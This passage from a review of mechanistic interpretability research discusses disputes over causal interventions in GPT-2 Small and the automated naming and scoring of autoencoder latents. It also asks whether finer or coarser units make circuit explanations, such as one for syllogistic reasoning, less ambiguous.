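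Wu and colleagues also thought that the result for GPT-2 Small was too weak to mislead anyone. The intervention changed 4.2 per cent of the answers in a model that does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time, and they saw this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing half of the model's preference for the right name is a large effect for one component, since several components together could change the answer. Wu and colleagues replied that this measure can exaggerate the effect. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone but the answer is the same.

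Both groups agree that information about the names' order is in the model's list of numbers after layer 8, and Wu and colleagues found that it was spread over many attention heads there. Earlier researchers had identified heads 6 and 10 as responsible. Matching the name-order variable to head 6 alone produced the predicted answer 0 per cent of the time, and adding head 10 raised this to less than 20 per cent. Both heads matter, since leaving out either one reduced the match more than leaving out any other head, but a name that assigns the job to one head overstates its role.

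The dispute has led to more careful experiments. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as one that is inactive when the network runs normally but influences behaviour during an intervention. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers can't detect misleading interventions just by measuring how unusual the altered state is, because harmless interventions also produce unusual states. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) still reports that measurement, but also repeats the same intervention at five depths and on three sets of prompts. An accidental pathway would be unlikely to produce the same pattern every time.

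### Where the names come from

An autoencoder's latents are identified only by number. To name one, a researcher usually collects the passages of text that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. When there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers give this job to another language model. That model was trained on human writing, so its labels draw on semantic knowledge that the autoencoder did not use. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human labelling bias among the limitations of the whole approach, and the labelling model may well share that bias.

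A label of this kind describes what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does. A feature that is active for passages about whales might raise the score of "ocean" and have no effect on "mammal". In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) changed features, observed the model's output, and found that the usual labels failed to capture the features' effects. Labels based on those effects did better, and combining both kinds of information worked best. Effect-based labels also helped them find inputs that activate features previously thought to be dead.

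Scoring the labels is also difficult. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns shortcuts in the data used for scoring. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automatic system with human experts on six circuits from earlier research. The system seemed competitive, but it may have memorized or guessed the published explanations. The experts' explanations were also sometimes subjective or incomplete. The paper therefore proposes testing whether components with the same supposed role can replace each other, which doesn't require an expert's explanation.

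Naming a latent can help an investigator predict when it will be active. Suppose she finds that raising latent 812 makes the word "animals" more likely in 95 per cent of her prompts. Calling the latent "mammal" doesn't improve that prediction, but it lets her make new ones, for example that the latent will be active for "the dolphin nursed her calf" and inactive for "the shark laid an egg". If these are right, the name summarises many cases that she would otherwise have to list. She could test whether the name helps by shuffling the names among the latents and seeing whether her predictions get worse.

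The name also lets her describe an error. If latent 812 is active for a passage about a whale shark, which is a fish, she can say that the model mistook the shark for a mammal. With only the number, she could record only that the latent was active. However, the label "mammals and whale sharks" fits the same data without implying a mistake, so she again needs a reason to prefer the simpler rule. Names for processes work the same way. "Suppression head" predicts that a head will lower a score, which the researchers measured, whereas "syllogistic reasoning" also suggests that a circuit will treat invalid arguments differently from valid ones, which they did not test.

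### Whether better units reduce the ambiguity

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports that researchers use the word "feature" for single units, directions, entries in an autoencoder's dictionary and parts of a circuit.

Changing the size of a circuit's components seems to solve one problem but create another. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components stay much the same across inputs, but they also look alike across unrelated tasks, largely because they share the same blocks of units. Circuits made of single units differ between tasks, but they also vary across inputs within one task. If these results hold for syllogisms, a circuit of large components might not be specific to Barbara, and a circuit of single units might describe only one example of it.

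Features from autoencoders might offer a middle way, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits built from them are any closer to unique. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives reason for doubt, reporting that autoencoder features can still mix several meanings and duplicate one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also points out that these features are only one of the possible ways to divide up a model's activity, so an explanation that uses them depends on that choice.

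The most encouraging result comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. An investigator looking for Barbara should therefore begin with syllogisms that the model completes confidently. She would still have to check invalid arguments, because a model can be just as confident about a fallacy.
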